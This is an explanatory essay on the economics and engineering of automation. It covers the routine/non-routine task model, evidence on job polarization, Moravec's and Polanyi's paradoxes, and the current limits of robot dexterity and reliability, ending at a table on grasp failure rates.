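# Which Kinds of Work Are Hard to Automate: Physical Skill, Training Time and the Limits of Two-Axis Models

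## What is the two-axis model of automation, and what does it explain?

Economists who study automation usually start by sorting work into types. The best-known scheme, the two-axis model, classifies each piece of work as routine or non-routine and as cognitive or manual. Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003), in *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, set out the model to explain why American employers wanted more college graduates as computers became cheaper. Its main prediction is that machines take over routine work, whether clerical or physical, and people keep the rest. Much later research on technology, wages and inequality starts from that division.

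A fast-food cook learns the work in days, since the steps are few and every ingredient has its place. A nightclub bouncer also needs little training. People still do both jobs, yet computers took over much of bookkeeping decades ago, even though it rests on arithmetic that people spend years learning. Automation has therefore not simply started with the easiest jobs and worked upwards. The two-axis model explains the bookkeeper well and the bouncer fairly well, but the cook is a problem because economists disagree about which part of the grid fast-food work belongs in.

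### Tasks, jobs and occupations

A task is one unit of work, such as filling a fry basket or checking the date of birth on an ID card. A job is the bundle of tasks that an employer pays one person to do. An occupation is a statistical category that groups many similar jobs, such as cooks or security guards. Economists also distinguish tasks from skills. *The Changing Task Composition of the US Labor Market* (Autor and Price, 2013) defines a skill as a worker's stock of capabilities for performing tasks, which workers apply in exchange for wages.

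A job's training requirement is the time a typical worker needs to become proficient in it, including job-specific learning before hiring, such as law school for a lawyer. Because it measures how long people take to learn, it doesn't directly measure engineering complexity, which is how hard it is to build a machine that can do a task, regardless of how hard the task is for a person.

Automating a job also takes more than automating a task. To eliminate a job, a firm has to find a machine for every task in it, or reorganize the work so that nobody needs the remaining tasks. Cash machines are an example of the second approach. Autor and colleagues point out that they replaced many of the functions of bank tellers, although they cannot verify a signature or make polite conversation while counting out the money. A machine can also take over part of a job without eliminating the job. Computers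 that direct taxis to their passengers took over a routine task but left the rest of the work to the driver.

Most of the evidence on who does which tasks comes from two US government databases. The Department of Labor first published the Dictionary of Occupational Titles (DOT) in 1939 to help public employment offices match people with vacancies. Its examiners observed workplaces and eventually rated more than 12,000 detailed occupations on 44 scales, including training time, physical demands and temperament. The department revised the DOT four times, most recently in 1991, and then replaced it with O*NET, which describes occupations by tasks, abilities, skills and working conditions. O*NET's *Task Statements* file, which lists what people in each occupation do, has 18,796 entries. The DOT is still useful for comparing decades, but its examiners sampled few service-sector occupations, which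 makes it weaker evidence on jobs such as cook and bouncer.

### What "routine" means

Economists who use the two-axis model call a task routine if a machine or a person can do it by following rules that someone could write down. The usual word for this is "codifiable". This meaning is narrower than the everyday one, in which a routine job is dull or repetitive. Driving the same bus route every day is repetitive, but it is not routine in the economists' sense, because the driver constantly responds to traffic and pedestrians in ways that no rulebook covers.

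The definition rests on a view of computers as machines that follow instructions specified in advance. Autor and colleagues trace them back to the Jacquard loom of 1801, which wove patterns from instructions on punched cards. One surviving program, which produces a portrait of Jacquard himself in silk, needs over 10,000 cards. Modern computers are much faster, but the ones that mattered to employers in 2003 still needed somebody to specify every step. People could do this for checking how hot a steel finishing line is or positioning a windshield on a new car in a factory, but not for driving through city traffic or reading scrawled handwriting on a cheque.

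Both of those are hard to automate because most adults do them easily without knowing how, and so cannot explain the method to a programmer. In 1966 the philosopher Michael Polanyi observed that people can do many things whose rules they cannot state, which economists now call Polanyi's paradox.

This definition of "routine" complicates the grid because the boundary between routine and non-routine work moves as engineering improves and depends on where the work takes place. *Rise of the Machines* (Feng and Graetz, 2015) already listed driving, parts of legal research and some medical diagnosis as non-routine tasks that machines could do. A task that seems to need sharp eyes and adaptable hands may also become routine in a controlled environment, where objects, positions and events vary little. The economist Herbert Simon made this argument in 1960, and Autor and colleagues repeat it, though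 only in a footnote. It implies that the same physical action can be non-routine in a home kitchen and routine in a factory.

### The four cells

Crossing the two scales gives a grid of four cells. The examples and the expected effects below are those of Autor and colleagues.

| | Routine | Non-routine |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive | Record-keeping, calculation, repetitive customer service such as a bank teller's. Computers replace workers on a large scale. | Forming and testing hypotheses, medical diagnosis, legal writing, persuading and selling, managing others. Computers make workers more productive. |
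| Manual | Picking or sorting, repetitive assembly. Computers replace workers on a large scale. | Janitorial work, truck driving. Computers have little effect in either direction. |

Machinery had been replacing routine manual work since the Industrial Revolution, and computer control continued the trend. The effect of computers on routine cognitive work was new. Earlier technology had created more of this work, as nineteenth-century factories and railways needed more and more clerks to keep their records. Computers also increased the amount of record-keeping and calculation, but they could do the work themselves.

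In non-routine cognitive work, computers mostly helped workers. A lawyer with a good bibliographic search does better research, and a manager with up-to-date market information makes better decisions. As supporting information becomes cheaper, the judgement of the person using it becomes more valuable.

The remaining cell is non-routine manual work, where many economists would put both the cook and the bouncer. Autor, Levy and Murnane expected computers neither to replace these workers much nor to help them much, so they left this kind of work out of their formal model. The omission is easy to miss in summaries of the grid.

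The formal model itself is short. Output Q depends on routine labour (L<sub>R</sub>), computer capital (C) and non-routine labour (L<sub>N</sub>):

Q = (L<sub>R</sub> + C)<sup>1−β</sup> × L<sub>N</sub><sup>β</sup>

The number β lies between 0 and 1 and gives the weight of non-routine work in production. Routine labour and computers are added together inside the bracket, so either can replace the other. Firms therefore won't pay more for a unit of routine labour than for the computing that does the same work, and when the price of computing falls by 1 percent, pay for a unit of routine work also falls by 1 percent. Meanwhile, each non-routine worker has more calculation and record-keeping to draw on and becomes more valuable. Non-routine pay rises relative to routine pay by 1/β percent, which is 2 percent if β is one half. People who could do either kind of work move to non-routine work, and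 computers more than replace the routine labour they withdraw, so the economy uses more routine input even though fewer people supply it.

Treating computers as a perfect replacement for routine labour is a simplification. The argument requires only that computers replace people more easily in routine tasks than in non-routine ones.

### From DOT ratings to the grid

No DOT examiner had ever rated an occupation for how far someone could write down its rules. Autor, Levy and Murnane had to choose, from the scales that did exist, the ones that came closest. They settled on five, because they split non-routine cognitive work into an analytic and an interactive part:

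- Non-routine analytic: the level of mathematics the work requires, from adding two-digit numbers up to overseeing aerodynamic analyses of aircraft.
- Non-routine interactive: responsibility for directing, controlling and planning an activity. Examples include conducting a prosecution in court and commanding the crew of a fishing vessel.
- Routine cognitive: adaptability to work with set limits, tolerances or standards, such as operating a billing machine or checking the dimensions of bottles with gauges.
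- Routine manual: finger dexterity. The Department of Labor's handbook illustrates it with packing fruit, attaching hands to watches, and mixing and baking ingredients according to recipes.
- Non-routine manual: coordination of eye, hand and foot. Tending a machine that crimps eyelets is near the bottom of the scale, driving a bus is a step up, and gymnastics is at the top.

Some of these scales only loosely measure what they are meant to. Finger dexterity, for example, is a human ability, and plenty of work that needs nimble fingers follows no rules that anyone has been able to state. The choice of scales also affects the results. When the three economists tried broader combinations of DOT ratings, the overall pattern held, but the link between computers and falling routine cognitive work was statistically significant only for the 1990s.

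DOT ratings have no natural unit, so each one was converted into a percentile rank based on US jobs in 1960. The average score for the 1960 workforce is 50, and a score of 60 in a later year means that the average worker's job in that year stood at the 60th percentile of 1960 jobs. The ratings were then matched with census and survey data on who worked in which occupation.

Their first check found that industries with a lot of routine work before the computer era went on to buy more computers. An industry whose routine share of work in 1960 was ten percentage points higher than another's ranked, on average, about 19 percentiles higher in computer use by 1997. This meant that the share of its workers who used a computer on the job was roughly 13 percentage points higher. But the routine share accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in computer adoption across 140 industries, so other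 factors mattered a great deal.

### What happened to each kind of task

The main results are changes in the average task content of American jobs. Autor and Price later extended the series to 2009. They had to adjust for new occupational codes, so the columns for 2000 and 2009 are comparable with each other but not exactly with the earlier ones.

| Type of task | 1960 | 1970 | 1998 | 2000 (updated series) | 2009 (updated series) |
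|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-routine analytic | 50.0 | 51.9 | 58.7 | 64.2 | 63.9 |
| Non-routine interactive | 50.0 | 50.7 | 62.2 | 66.4 | 66.7 |
| Routine cognitive | 50.0 | 53.1 | 44.4 | 42.6 | 39.5 |
| Routine manual | 50.0 | 53.5 | 49.2 | 47.6 | 45.2 |
| Non-routine manual | 50.0 | 46.2 | 41.3 | 42.5 | 43.1 |

Both kinds of routine work were still growing in the 1960s. Between 1970 and 1998, routine cognitive work fell by 8.7 points and routine manual work by 4.3, while non-routine interactive work rose by 11.5.

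The timing fits the arrival of computers, but many other things changed in those decades, so Autor and colleagues compared industries that adopted computers at different speeds. The fastest adopters generally made the largest shifts out of routine work and into non-routine cognitive work in the 1970s, 1980s and 1990s. In the 1960s, before most workplaces had computers, the same industries showed no significant difference from the others. The change also happened mainly within industries, rather than through some industries growing and others shrinking. In the 1990s, shifts within industries accounted for nearly three-quarters of the fall in routine cognitive work.

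The content of individual occupations also changed. In 1976, the government's occupational handbook described secretaries as people who typed, took shorthand and dealt with callers. By 2000, it described them as training new staff and doing research on the internet. DOT examiners re-rated many occupations between 1977 and 1991, and routine cognitive demands had generally fallen most where computer use had grown most. Routine manual demands showed no such relationship. The evidence for the model within occupations is therefore much better for cognitive work than for manual work.

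Task shifts associated with computers could account for 60 to 90 percent of the growth in relative demand for college-educated workers from 1980 to 1998. This estimate includes changes within occupations as well as the movement of people between them. Counting only the movement between occupations, and starting in 1970, gives 20 to 25 percent. Autor, Levy and Murnane call the calculation illustrative, partly because it treats computer adoption as a cause of task change, when firms may well decide on both together.

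The updated figures confirm the decline of routine work. They also show that non-routine manual work, which had been shrinking since at least 1960, grew slightly after 2000. Non-routine cognitive work stopped growing at about the same time, which Autor and Price had not expected and could not explain. Women's routine cognitive score dropped by about 20 points between 1980 and 2009, as they moved out of clerical work, compared with about 7 points for men.

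### Job polarization

Job polarization occurs when high-paid and low-paid jobs each make up a growing share of employment while the share of middle-paid jobs falls. Economists documented it in the United States in 2006 and soon afterwards in Britain and other European countries.

The grid largely explains this pattern, because routine tasks cluster in the middle of the pay scale. Bookkeeping, clerical work and repetitive production all pay moderately well. Jobs based on analysis, persuasion or management tend to pay more, and jobs based on cleaning, serving or driving tend to pay less. If computers cut the demand for routine labour, middle-paid jobs are therefore hit hardest.

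This does not explain why low-paid jobs should grow. Workers who leave routine jobs need other work, but if they all move into cleaning and catering, one would expect wages there to collapse. *The Growth of Low-Skill Service Jobs...*, by David Autor and David Dorn (2013), addresses this question with a model of an economy that produces goods and services. Producing goods requires abstract tasks, which highly educated workers do, and routine tasks, which either less educated workers or computers can do. Services require manual work that only people can do.

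When computers become cheaper, firms use them in place of routine labour, and the pay for routine work falls. Some less educated workers find they can earn more in services and move there. The effect on service wages depends on consumers, who have more to spend because automation makes goods cheaper. If they readily buy more goods in place of services, service workers gain little, but if they want restaurant meals and haircuts as well as goods, demand for services rises, and employment and pay at the bottom can rise together. Polarization thus comes from a fall in the cost of routine work combined with a taste for variety, and it can happen without any automation of services.

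To test this, Autor and Dorn needed a single number for how routine an occupation is. They merged the five DOT measures into three (routine, manual and abstract) and defined routine task intensity, or RTI, as

RTI = ln(routine) − ln(manual) − ln(abstract)

where ln is the natural logarithm. Take an office job with invented ratings of 6 for routine, 1.5 for manual and 2 for abstract. Its score is 1.79 − 0.41 − 0.69, or 0.69. If the manual rating were 3, the score would be zero.

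Because the formula adds one term and subtracts two, an undemanding job can score as more routine-intensive than a demanding one with the same balance of tasks. A job rated 2 on all three measures scores −0.69, while a job rated 8 on all three scores −2.08. For occupations with low ratings on all three measures, a high score is therefore weak evidence that a programmer could write down the rules for doing the work.

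Autor and Dorn then looked at low-skill service occupations, such as food service workers, security guards, cleaners, gardeners, home health aides and hairdressers. The share of all US working hours in these jobs grew by 30 percent between 1980 and 2005, after being flat or falling for three decades. Among workers who had not gone to college, it grew by more than half. When they recalculated the employment figures with service occupations held at their 1980 level, most of the growth at the bottom of the pay scale disappeared.

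They also compared 722 local labour markets. Places that started with more routine employment adopted computers faster, and more of their less educated workers moved into services. A purely national cause, such as a change in federal policy, would not easily produce that local pattern, so I see no need to rely on the national trend alone.

In *Tasks, Automation, and the Rise in US Wage Inequality* (2022), Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo divided American workers into groups by education, age, sex and other characteristics, and followed their wages over four decades. They attribute between 50 and 70 percent of the change in the US wage structure to a relative fall in pay among groups that specialized in routine tasks in rapidly automating industries. However, their calculation assumes part of the two-axis model. They did not observe which tasks machines took over in each industry, and assumed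 that automation affected the routine occupations there. The estimate is good evidence that the distinction between routine and non-routine work matters for wages overall, but it doesn't show whether any particular job is classified correctly.

### Where the cook and the bouncer belong

Some jobs are easy to place on the two axes. Bookkeeping is routine cognitive work, legal writing is non-routine cognitive work, and cleaning a building is non-routine manual work. Long training did not protect bookkeeping from automation, because the rules of arithmetic and double entry have been in textbooks for centuries.

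The bouncer is also conventionally placed in the non-routine manual cell. An essay published by IEET, the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, quotes a 2015 list by Autor of typical manual jobs, which includes both food preparation, the cook's work, and "numerous jobs in security and protective services". But the bouncer's tasks fall into several cells. Comparing a date of birth with today's date is highly routine cognitive work. Talking an angry customer into going home is persuasion, which Autor and colleagues list as non-routine cognitive. Only the physical tasks, such as separating two people in a crowd, are clearly non-routine and manual. Still, most of what a club pays a bouncer to do is non-routine on any reading, so the model correctly predicts little automation.

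Researchers agree less about how to classify the cook. Autor and Price list preparing a meal, driving a truck through city traffic and cleaning a hotel room as manual work that people find straightforward but software engineers find extraordinarily complex, which makes cooking non-routine. Feng and Graetz argue that preparing fast food might well count as routine by the 2003 definition, because it takes place in a controlled environment and consists of a limited number of simple steps. They add that the technology to automate it already existed when they were writing. The DOT measures do little to settle the disagreement, because the handbook gives "mixes and bakes ingredients according to recipes" as an example of finger dexterity, the measure of routine manual work.

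Part of the disagreement arises because "cooking" covers different tasks. "Preparing a meal" includes the work of a home cook who improvises with whatever is in the refrigerator, and no one has written down rules for that. Assembling the same burger several hundred times a day from identical parts is much closer to the repetitive assembly that Autor, Levy and Murnane classify as routine manual work.

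Whether fast-food cooking counts as routine determines whether the model can explain why people still do it. If it is non-routine, the model predicts its survival, but it is hard to say which of its few simple steps nobody could write down. If it is routine, the model predicts that machines should have taken it over, so its survival is a puzzle, as Feng and Graetz say. They offer an economic explanation in the published version of their work, *Training Requirements, Automation, and Job Polarisation* (2020), where they argue that when two tasks are equally complex to engineer, firms automate the one that takes people longer to learn.

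## Why can a job that people learn in a day be hard for a machine?

Feng and Graetz's explanation works only if training time and engineering complexity are separate quantities. A day's training covers only what a new worker cannot already do, while the builders of a machine have to supply every ability the job requires. A job can therefore be quick to learn and hard to automate, although many people assume that short training means simple work.

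### What training time measures

An employer who says that a job takes a day to learn is assuming an ordinary adult, who can already see, walk, grasp things and hold a conversation. Training time therefore measures the gap between what nearly all adults can do and what the job requires. It leaves out the abilities that applicants already have, however complicated they are.

Training time depends on what workers already know. A stock clerk learns to shelve boxes by their labels in a few hours because every applicant can read. Where few adults can read, the same job would take many months to learn, with most of that time spent on reading lessons, but a machine would need the same abilities to do it.

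In Feng and Graetz's model, each task has a complexity, σ, and the cost of designing a machine for the task always rises with σ. Training time rises with σ only for training-intensive tasks, where a worker with learning ability s spends a share σ/s of working life on training. The other tasks, called innate-ability tasks, rest on abilities that all people develop early, so nearly every adult can do them with little or no training. Feng and Graetz set the training time for these tasks at zero, whatever the value of σ.

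Suppose two tasks each have a complexity of 0.4, and a worker has a learning ability of 2. If one task is training-intensive, the worker spends 0.4/2, or a fifth of a working life, learning it. If the other is an innate-ability task, the worker spends no time learning it. A machine costs the same to design for either task. A task that takes little training can therefore have any level of engineering complexity, including a very low one. Feng and Graetz's examples of innate-ability tasks range from crushing rocks, which is easy to mechanize, to driving a car and looking after children. Driving is a debatable example, since most people take lessons. Many real tasks fall between the two types.

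### A first shift in a kitchen

Consider someone with no experience who starts work as an assistant in a busy restaurant kitchen.

| Task | What the worker brings | What the first shift adds |
|---|---|---|
| Scrubbing a greasy pan | Holding a slippery object, judging how hard to press, seeing where grease remains | Which sponge and detergent to use |
| Putting away glasses | Telling glass from plastic, gripping lightly, noticing a crack | Which shelf each glass goes on |
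| Carrying a full tray to the cooks | Balancing, guessing where other people are about to step, stopping without a spill | The usual route, and what to shout when passing behind someone |
| Responding to "get me the other one, the big one" | Working out from the situation what the cook means | Where the kitchen keeps its large pans |

A colleague could explain everything in the right-hand column in half an hour. The worker spent a childhood acquiring the skills in the middle column, which no employer counts as training. Some of these skills work too fast for conscious thought or for any correction based on sight. When a wet pan starts to slip, the fingers tighten within about 75 milliseconds, according to *Neuro Inspired Robotics* (Zhang and Deng, 2026), a survey of what robot designers could borrow from the nervous system.

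The instructions in the right-hand column are also useless without the abilities in the middle one. *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025), by the robotics company Physical Intelligence, uses the example of a sandwich. Telling a robot to start by picking up the knife doesn't help if the robot can't pick up a knife.

Engineers don't always have to reproduce the abilities in the middle column. A dishwasher cleans plates without finding the dirt, because it sprays every surface inside a closed box. But someone still has to scrape, load and put away the plates, and those tasks need the abilities that the dishwasher can do without when it washes.

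### Moravec's paradox

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, wrote in his 1988 book *Mind Children* that it was "comparatively easy" to make computers perform like adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, but "difficult or impossible" to give them a one-year-old's perception and mobility. Other AI researchers, including Rodney Brooks and Marvin Minsky, made similar observations in the 1980s, and the pattern is now called Moravec's paradox.

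His claim is about intrinsic difficulty, meaning how much information processing or dexterity a task takes, whoever or whatever does it. *Ripples and Puddles* (Moravec, 2000) gives figures for vision. At each of about a million points on the retina, dozens of neurons check for an edge about ten times a second. A computer program needs more than 100 calculations for each check, so it has to do over a billion calculations a second just to find edges, before it has recognized anything. Addition, by contrast, took only a few cogwheels in Blaise Pascal's seventeenth-century calculator.

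Feng and Graetz also compare the computing power that two machines needed for different tasks. UNIVAC I, a computer from 1951, did arithmetic far faster than people could while running at 2,000 instructions per second. ASIMO, a humanoid robot from 2000 that could walk, recognize faces and process speech, needed about 4 billion, or two million times as many. They acknowledge that computing power is an imperfect measure of difficulty. ASIMO also did these things much less well than a small child does.

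Moravec's explanation was evolutionary. Animals that could act quickly and correctly on uncertain perceptions tended to survive, so natural selection has been improving perception and movement for hundreds of millions of years. Abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old. People see and move so well that they don't notice how difficult it is, while abstract reasoning seems harder to them than it is because they are poorly adapted to it.

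In his 2000 essay, Moravec argues that clerks and bookkeepers need long training because paperwork uses old abilities, such as handling objects and following instructions, in an unnaturally narrow and unforgiving way. Someone gathering berries can drop one without much loss, but a clerk who drops a digit may spoil the whole calculation. Clerks also have to ignore noise down the hall, although noticing such things helped their ancestors survive. On this view, the human brain is badly suited to bookkeeping, even though the calculations themselves are small.

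*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) gives much the same account, in which people's most innate skills are the ones most critical to survival and need not be simple. Ege Erdil, then a researcher at the research group Epoch AI, accepts part of this account but corrects it on two points. First, the human genome is far too small to store a skill such as grasping a glass. The brain has around 100 trillion connections, while the genome has only about 3 billion base pairs, the letters of its code. Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, concludes that evolution must have produced a brain that learns such skills efficiently, and that each person learns them in childhood.

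Erdil's other correction is that a skill isn't necessarily hard to automate just because it is old. Basic communication is old, yet computers exchange information much faster than people do. He suggests that natural selection put little pressure on communication, since an animal gains little from communicating well when others communicate badly. Only skills that are both old and valuable for reproduction should be hard for engineers to match. Erdil therefore expected AI to take over much of mathematics and software engineering before plumbing or car repair, and so far that order has held.

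### Polanyi's paradox

Polanyi's paradox concerns what people can explain, rather than how much processing a task takes. The philosopher was not writing about employment when he remarked that "we can know more than we can tell." Autor (2014) named the paradox and applied it to jobs in *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth*. Nobody can spell out for a programmer every step of breaking an egg on the edge of a bowl, identifying a bird from a glimpse or writing a persuasive paragraph.

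Those examples come from both ends of the labour market, which is how Autor connects the paradox to job polarization. Professionals, cooks and cleaners all rely on judgement that they cannot fully explain, while many middle-paid workers do routine tasks. In the United States, the four main groups of middle-skill occupations (sales, office work, production, and machine operation and labouring) fell from 60 percent of employment in 1979 to 46 percent in 2012. Autor also lists trade, offshoring and weaker unions among the causes of changes in employment and pay, so the fall can't be attributed to Polanyi's paradox alone.

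In a footnote, Autor treats Moravec's paradox as another name for the same phenomenon, but prefers Polanyi's paradox because it supplies a reason. People invented arithmetic and logic as formal tools with explicit rules, whereas walking and common sense evolved, so engineers have to reverse-engineer their rules. This is a good explanation of why the two paradoxes so often apply to the same tasks. They can also apply to different ones, because a task with no known rules may need little computation and a task with clear rules may need a great deal.

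### Four tasks that test the paradoxes

| Task | Does it take much computation? | Can people state the rules? | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bookkeeping | No | Yes | Computers took over much of it decades ago |
| Walking | Yes | No | Robots can walk, but stairs and doorways still cause trouble |
| Face recognition | Yes | No | Computers were poor at it for decades and now do it well |
| Chess | Less than perception | Only the rules of play, not how to choose a good move | A computer beat the world champion in 1997 |

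Bookkeeping and walking each fit both paradoxes, so neither example helps anyone choose between them. For Quanta Magazine's *Why do humanoid robots still struggle with the small stuff* (2026), a reporter asked two leading roboticists whether their best-known humanoid robots could manage any set of stairs or any doorway. Jonathan Hurst of Agility Robotics answered "Not reliably", and Scott Kuindersma, formerly of Boston Dynamics, did not think the problem was "totally solved".

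Face recognition was hard to automate as long as programmers tried to write the rules. Computer vision then improved abruptly around 2012, when researchers trained large neural networks on graphics processors. Polanyi was right that people can't explain how they recognize a face, but this no longer prevents a machine from doing it. The advance fits Moravec's claim better, since it required a great deal of computing power.

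Grandmasters cannot fully explain how they see a promising move, so Polanyi's paradox suggests that chess should be hard to automate, while Moravec's suggests that it should be fairly easy. Deep Blue, the computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, didn't need the grandmasters' unstated rules because it searched enormous numbers of positions and scored them with a formula that its programmers had carefully tuned.

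Other problems are hard for a machine even though people can state a complete rule for solving them. To find the shortest round trip through a set of cities, a machine can measure every possible route and keep the shortest, but 20 cities have about 60 quadrillion routes. Faster methods exist, but nobody knows one that is fast for every large case. Knowing the rules is therefore not always enough to automate a task, and, as chess illustrates, it isn't necessary either.

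### Is the pattern a selection effect?

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan disputes the evidence for Moravec's paradox in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (2026). He points out that nobody has taken a sample of tasks, rated how hard each is for people and for machines, and checked whether tasks that are easier for people are harder for machines. Researchers pay little attention to tasks that are easy for both, such as playing tic-tac-toe or measuring the brightness of an image. They also avoid tasks that seem hopeless for both, such as predicting hit songs. The remaining tasks are easy for one and hard for the other, so they seem to confirm the paradox.

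An earlier essay, *Moravec's paradox comes from the availability heuristic*, attributes the same pattern to people remembering the surprising cases. It concludes that how hard a task is for people has little or no relation to how hard it is for machines, rather than an inverse one.

This is a strong objection to the popular version of the paradox, which says that whatever is easy for people is hard for machines. It is a weaker objection to what Moravec wrote in 1988, because he compared only formal reasoning with perception and movement. In a comment on the earlier essay, a reader suggested why that comparison might hold. Suppose that each kind of ability has its own scale of difficulty, and that people cover only a small part of each scale. Visual tasks that range from easy to very hard for a person might lie between 8 and 9 out of 10, while the same range for symbolic tasks might run from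 0.5 to 1.5. Within each scale, the tasks that are harder for people would also be harder for machines, but even a hard symbolic problem would take less computation than an easy visual one. The numbers are invented, and the suggestion needs the systematic test that Narayanan says is missing.

Lists of jobs have a similar bias, because tasks that are easy for both people and machines tend to disappear from paid work, as operating a lift largely has. Many of the remaining jobs that people learn quickly are therefore ones that machines do badly or expensively, so their survival is weak evidence that quickly learned work is generally hard to automate.

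Narayanan also doubts the evolutionary explanation. The reasoning programs that Moravec admired in 1988 worked only in narrow settings with fully specified rules. Reasoning about the real world needs common sense, which is supposed to be one of the old and difficult abilities, so abstract reasoning may not be a separate skill that evolved late. This is a good reason not to treat all reasoning as easy for machines, but it doesn't show that perception and movement are any easier. Erdil calls his own account speculative. How long ago an ability evolved is at best a rough guide to which tasks will be hard for machines, and it cannot show how long they will stay hard. Computer vision was once a standard example of the paradox but then improved suddenly, and Narayanan warns that robotics could do the same.

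### Learning without rules

Machine learning weakens Polanyi's paradox as an explanation of what machines cannot do. Instead of writing rules, engineers give a system many examples, or let it practise and score the results. In 2014, Autor described this as an attempt to overcome the paradox, although he thought the remaining challenges were immense.

*Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, a 2026 essay, uses the example of Cook Ding, a butcher in an ancient Chinese story whose knife never meets bone. A programmer who tried to write a rule for every angle and pressure of the knife would never finish. Robots have instead made progress on such skills through imitation and trial and error. So the two-axis model's central test, whether anyone can write down the rules, no longer marks the limit of what machines can do. Engineers also need to know whether they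 can get enough examples, or enough practice with a clear measure of success.

Physical Intelligence offers a rival explanation of Moravec's paradox, arguing that people have recorded vast quantities of their words but hardly any of their movements. Nobody posts instructions for moving an arm while cleaning a greasy pan, because everyone knows how to do it and nobody can put it into words.

Robots have far less training data than large vision-language models. In *Closing the 100,000 Year "Data Gap" in Robotics* (2025), Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, estimates that a person would need about 100,000 years to read or view the material used to train one of these models. All the publicly available robot data amounts to about 20,000 hours, or a little over two years, according to *HumanScale* (2026). Robot data is also expensive to collect, since a trained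 operator usually has to steer a robot through each movement.

Simulation can fill part of the gap. Goldberg says it works well for robots that fly or walk but is notoriously unreliable for handling objects. Grip depends on friction and tiny changes in shape, and an error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water.

Video of people at work is easier to get, and companies have begun to collect it. Understanding AI's *Robot startups are trying everything* describes a cleaning service whose workers wore cameras under the brims of their baseball caps so it could sell the recordings to robot makers.

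Two experiments support the data explanation. Physical Intelligence trained a robot model on household challenges that an outside roboticist had proposed, including washing a greasy pan and making a peanut butter sandwich. Most tasks needed under nine hours of new data, and the model succeeded in 52 percent of attempts on average. A model that had learned from text and images but not from earlier robot data never succeeded, even after the same new training.

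The other experiment, reported by the developers of a system called Dyna-2, varied the amount of human video from 1,000 hours to a million while keeping the later robot training the same. According to *ZEGO* (2026), the average score on 14 physical tasks rose from 20 to 53 percent. That is an average gain of 11 percentage points for each tenfold increase in video, and even a thousandfold increase left the score not far above half.

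Zhang and Deng reply that a shortage of data cannot be the whole explanation. A seven-year-old with only seven years of experience in one body can open an unfamiliar drawer on the first try. Robots still fail at tasks this simple after training on more than a million recorded movements from dozens of machines. Zhang and Deng attribute the difference to design. For example, most robot programs specify where a hand should go, while the nervous system also adjusts how firmly the arm holds its position, so that a drawer or slot can guide the movement. They present their proposed designs as hypotheses that still need testing.

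Erdil's account makes the two explanations compatible. If evolution produced a brain that learns movement from little experience, machines with less efficient learning methods need far more data to reach the same skill. Engineers can collect more recordings or develop better learning methods and robot bodies. Video alone seems most likely to be insufficient for tasks that depend on touch, because a camera doesn't record how hard a hand is pressing.

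### Scarce skill and complex skill

People often call kitchen and cleaning work "low-skilled", which is accurate only in the sense that the work needs few skills that other adults lack. A kitchen assistant's abilities are common, but they are complex, in that engineers find them hard to reproduce. Long arithmetic by hand is a scarcer skill but a much less complex one. A surgeon's skill is both complex and scarce, so high pay and long training don't always mean that a job is easy to automate.

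Erdil suggests that the confusion arises because people judge how hard something is by comparing themselves with the best performers. Mathematics looks hard because some mathematicians are many times more productive than others, while picking up a cup looks easy because nearly everyone can do it. He proposes treating a wide gap between the typical person and the best, after equal training, as a sign that machines will master a task earlier, though he acknowledges that this doesn't always work.

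Pay depends on how scarce a skill is rather than how complex it is. A restaurant doesn't need to pay extra for good balance or the ability to recognize a glass, because almost every applicant has both. Autor argues that manual service jobs in general need little formal education or training, so a very large number of people could do them, and this tends to hold wages down even where machines cannot do the work. The number of people who enter a job affects pay in office work too. Autor cites research showing that when American house prices rose, so many people became estate agents that their average earnings did not rise.

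Automation can also make a job's skills less scarce without making the remaining work easier for a machine. In the warehouses of online retailers, workers once had to learn how to store goods so that they could find them again. Software now decides where everything goes and directs workers through a hand-held device. The workers still walk, recognize objects, pick them up and pack them, and Feng and Graetz note that the change has cut the training they need to a minimum. Across American occupations, they found that employment and wages grew more slowly where training requirements had fallen further. This is consistent with pay depending on how scarce a skill is, although falling demand for the workers could also have slowed the growth of both.

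## How much physical work can robots do now?

Robots now move parcels, hand over cups of coffee and drive taxis for paying customers. They do best where engineers have made the surroundings predictable, and people still step in when something unusual happens. Picking and packing mixed goods in a warehouse is still much harder, because the objects vary widely and a robot has to handle them all day with very few mistakes.

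### What makes handling objects difficult

In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (September 2025), the roboticist Rodney Brooks described an experiment by Roland Johansson, who studies human touch at Umeå University in Sweden. A woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. She then tried again with numbed fingertips and took about four times as long. She could still see the matches and feel forces in the rest of her hand, but she repeatedly failed to pick one up and then fumbled as she turned it the right way round.

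A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors in its hairless skin, including roughly 1,000 at the tip of each finger. Some respond to the tiny vibrations of an object starting to slip. Muscles and tendons have their own sensors for stretch and force. Robot hands have far fewer sensors. Brooks writes that the most common kind is still a pair of parallel fingers that open and close, a design from the 1960s, and that the main alternative is a suction cup. He says nobody has yet built jointed fingers strong and durable enough for industrial use.

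Soft objects are hard for robots to handle because they have no fixed shape. Benjie Holson, a roboticist who works with Brooks, points out that a wooden block can rest on only six sides, while a towel can bunch up in endless ways. Clutter is also a problem because it hides objects from a robot's cameras. A person can find the right object in the inner pocket of a bag by feel.

Robots can fold towels and T-shirts, but Holson explains why videos of this are a poor guide to how well robots can do other tasks. Folding takes little force at the wrist, the hand only has to open and close, a camera can see the grip, and an error of one to three centimetres does no harm. Few of these conditions hold for buttoning a shirt.

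Recovering from mistakes matters as much as avoiding them. The woman with numbed fingertips failed many times, but she noticed each failure, straightened the matches in the box and tried again until one lit. A robot that can't do the same needs a person standing by.

### Reliability over a working day

A robot that makes 200 grasps an hour makes 1,600 in an eight-hour shift. If 99 percent of them succeed, 16 fail, compared with about 1.6 at a 99.9 percent success rate. The last column of the table assumes that grasps are independent of each other.

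| Success rate per grasp | Expected failures per shift | Chance of a shift with no failures |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 16 | About 1 in 10 million |
| 99.9% | 1.6 | About 20% |
| 99.99% | 0.16 | About 85% |

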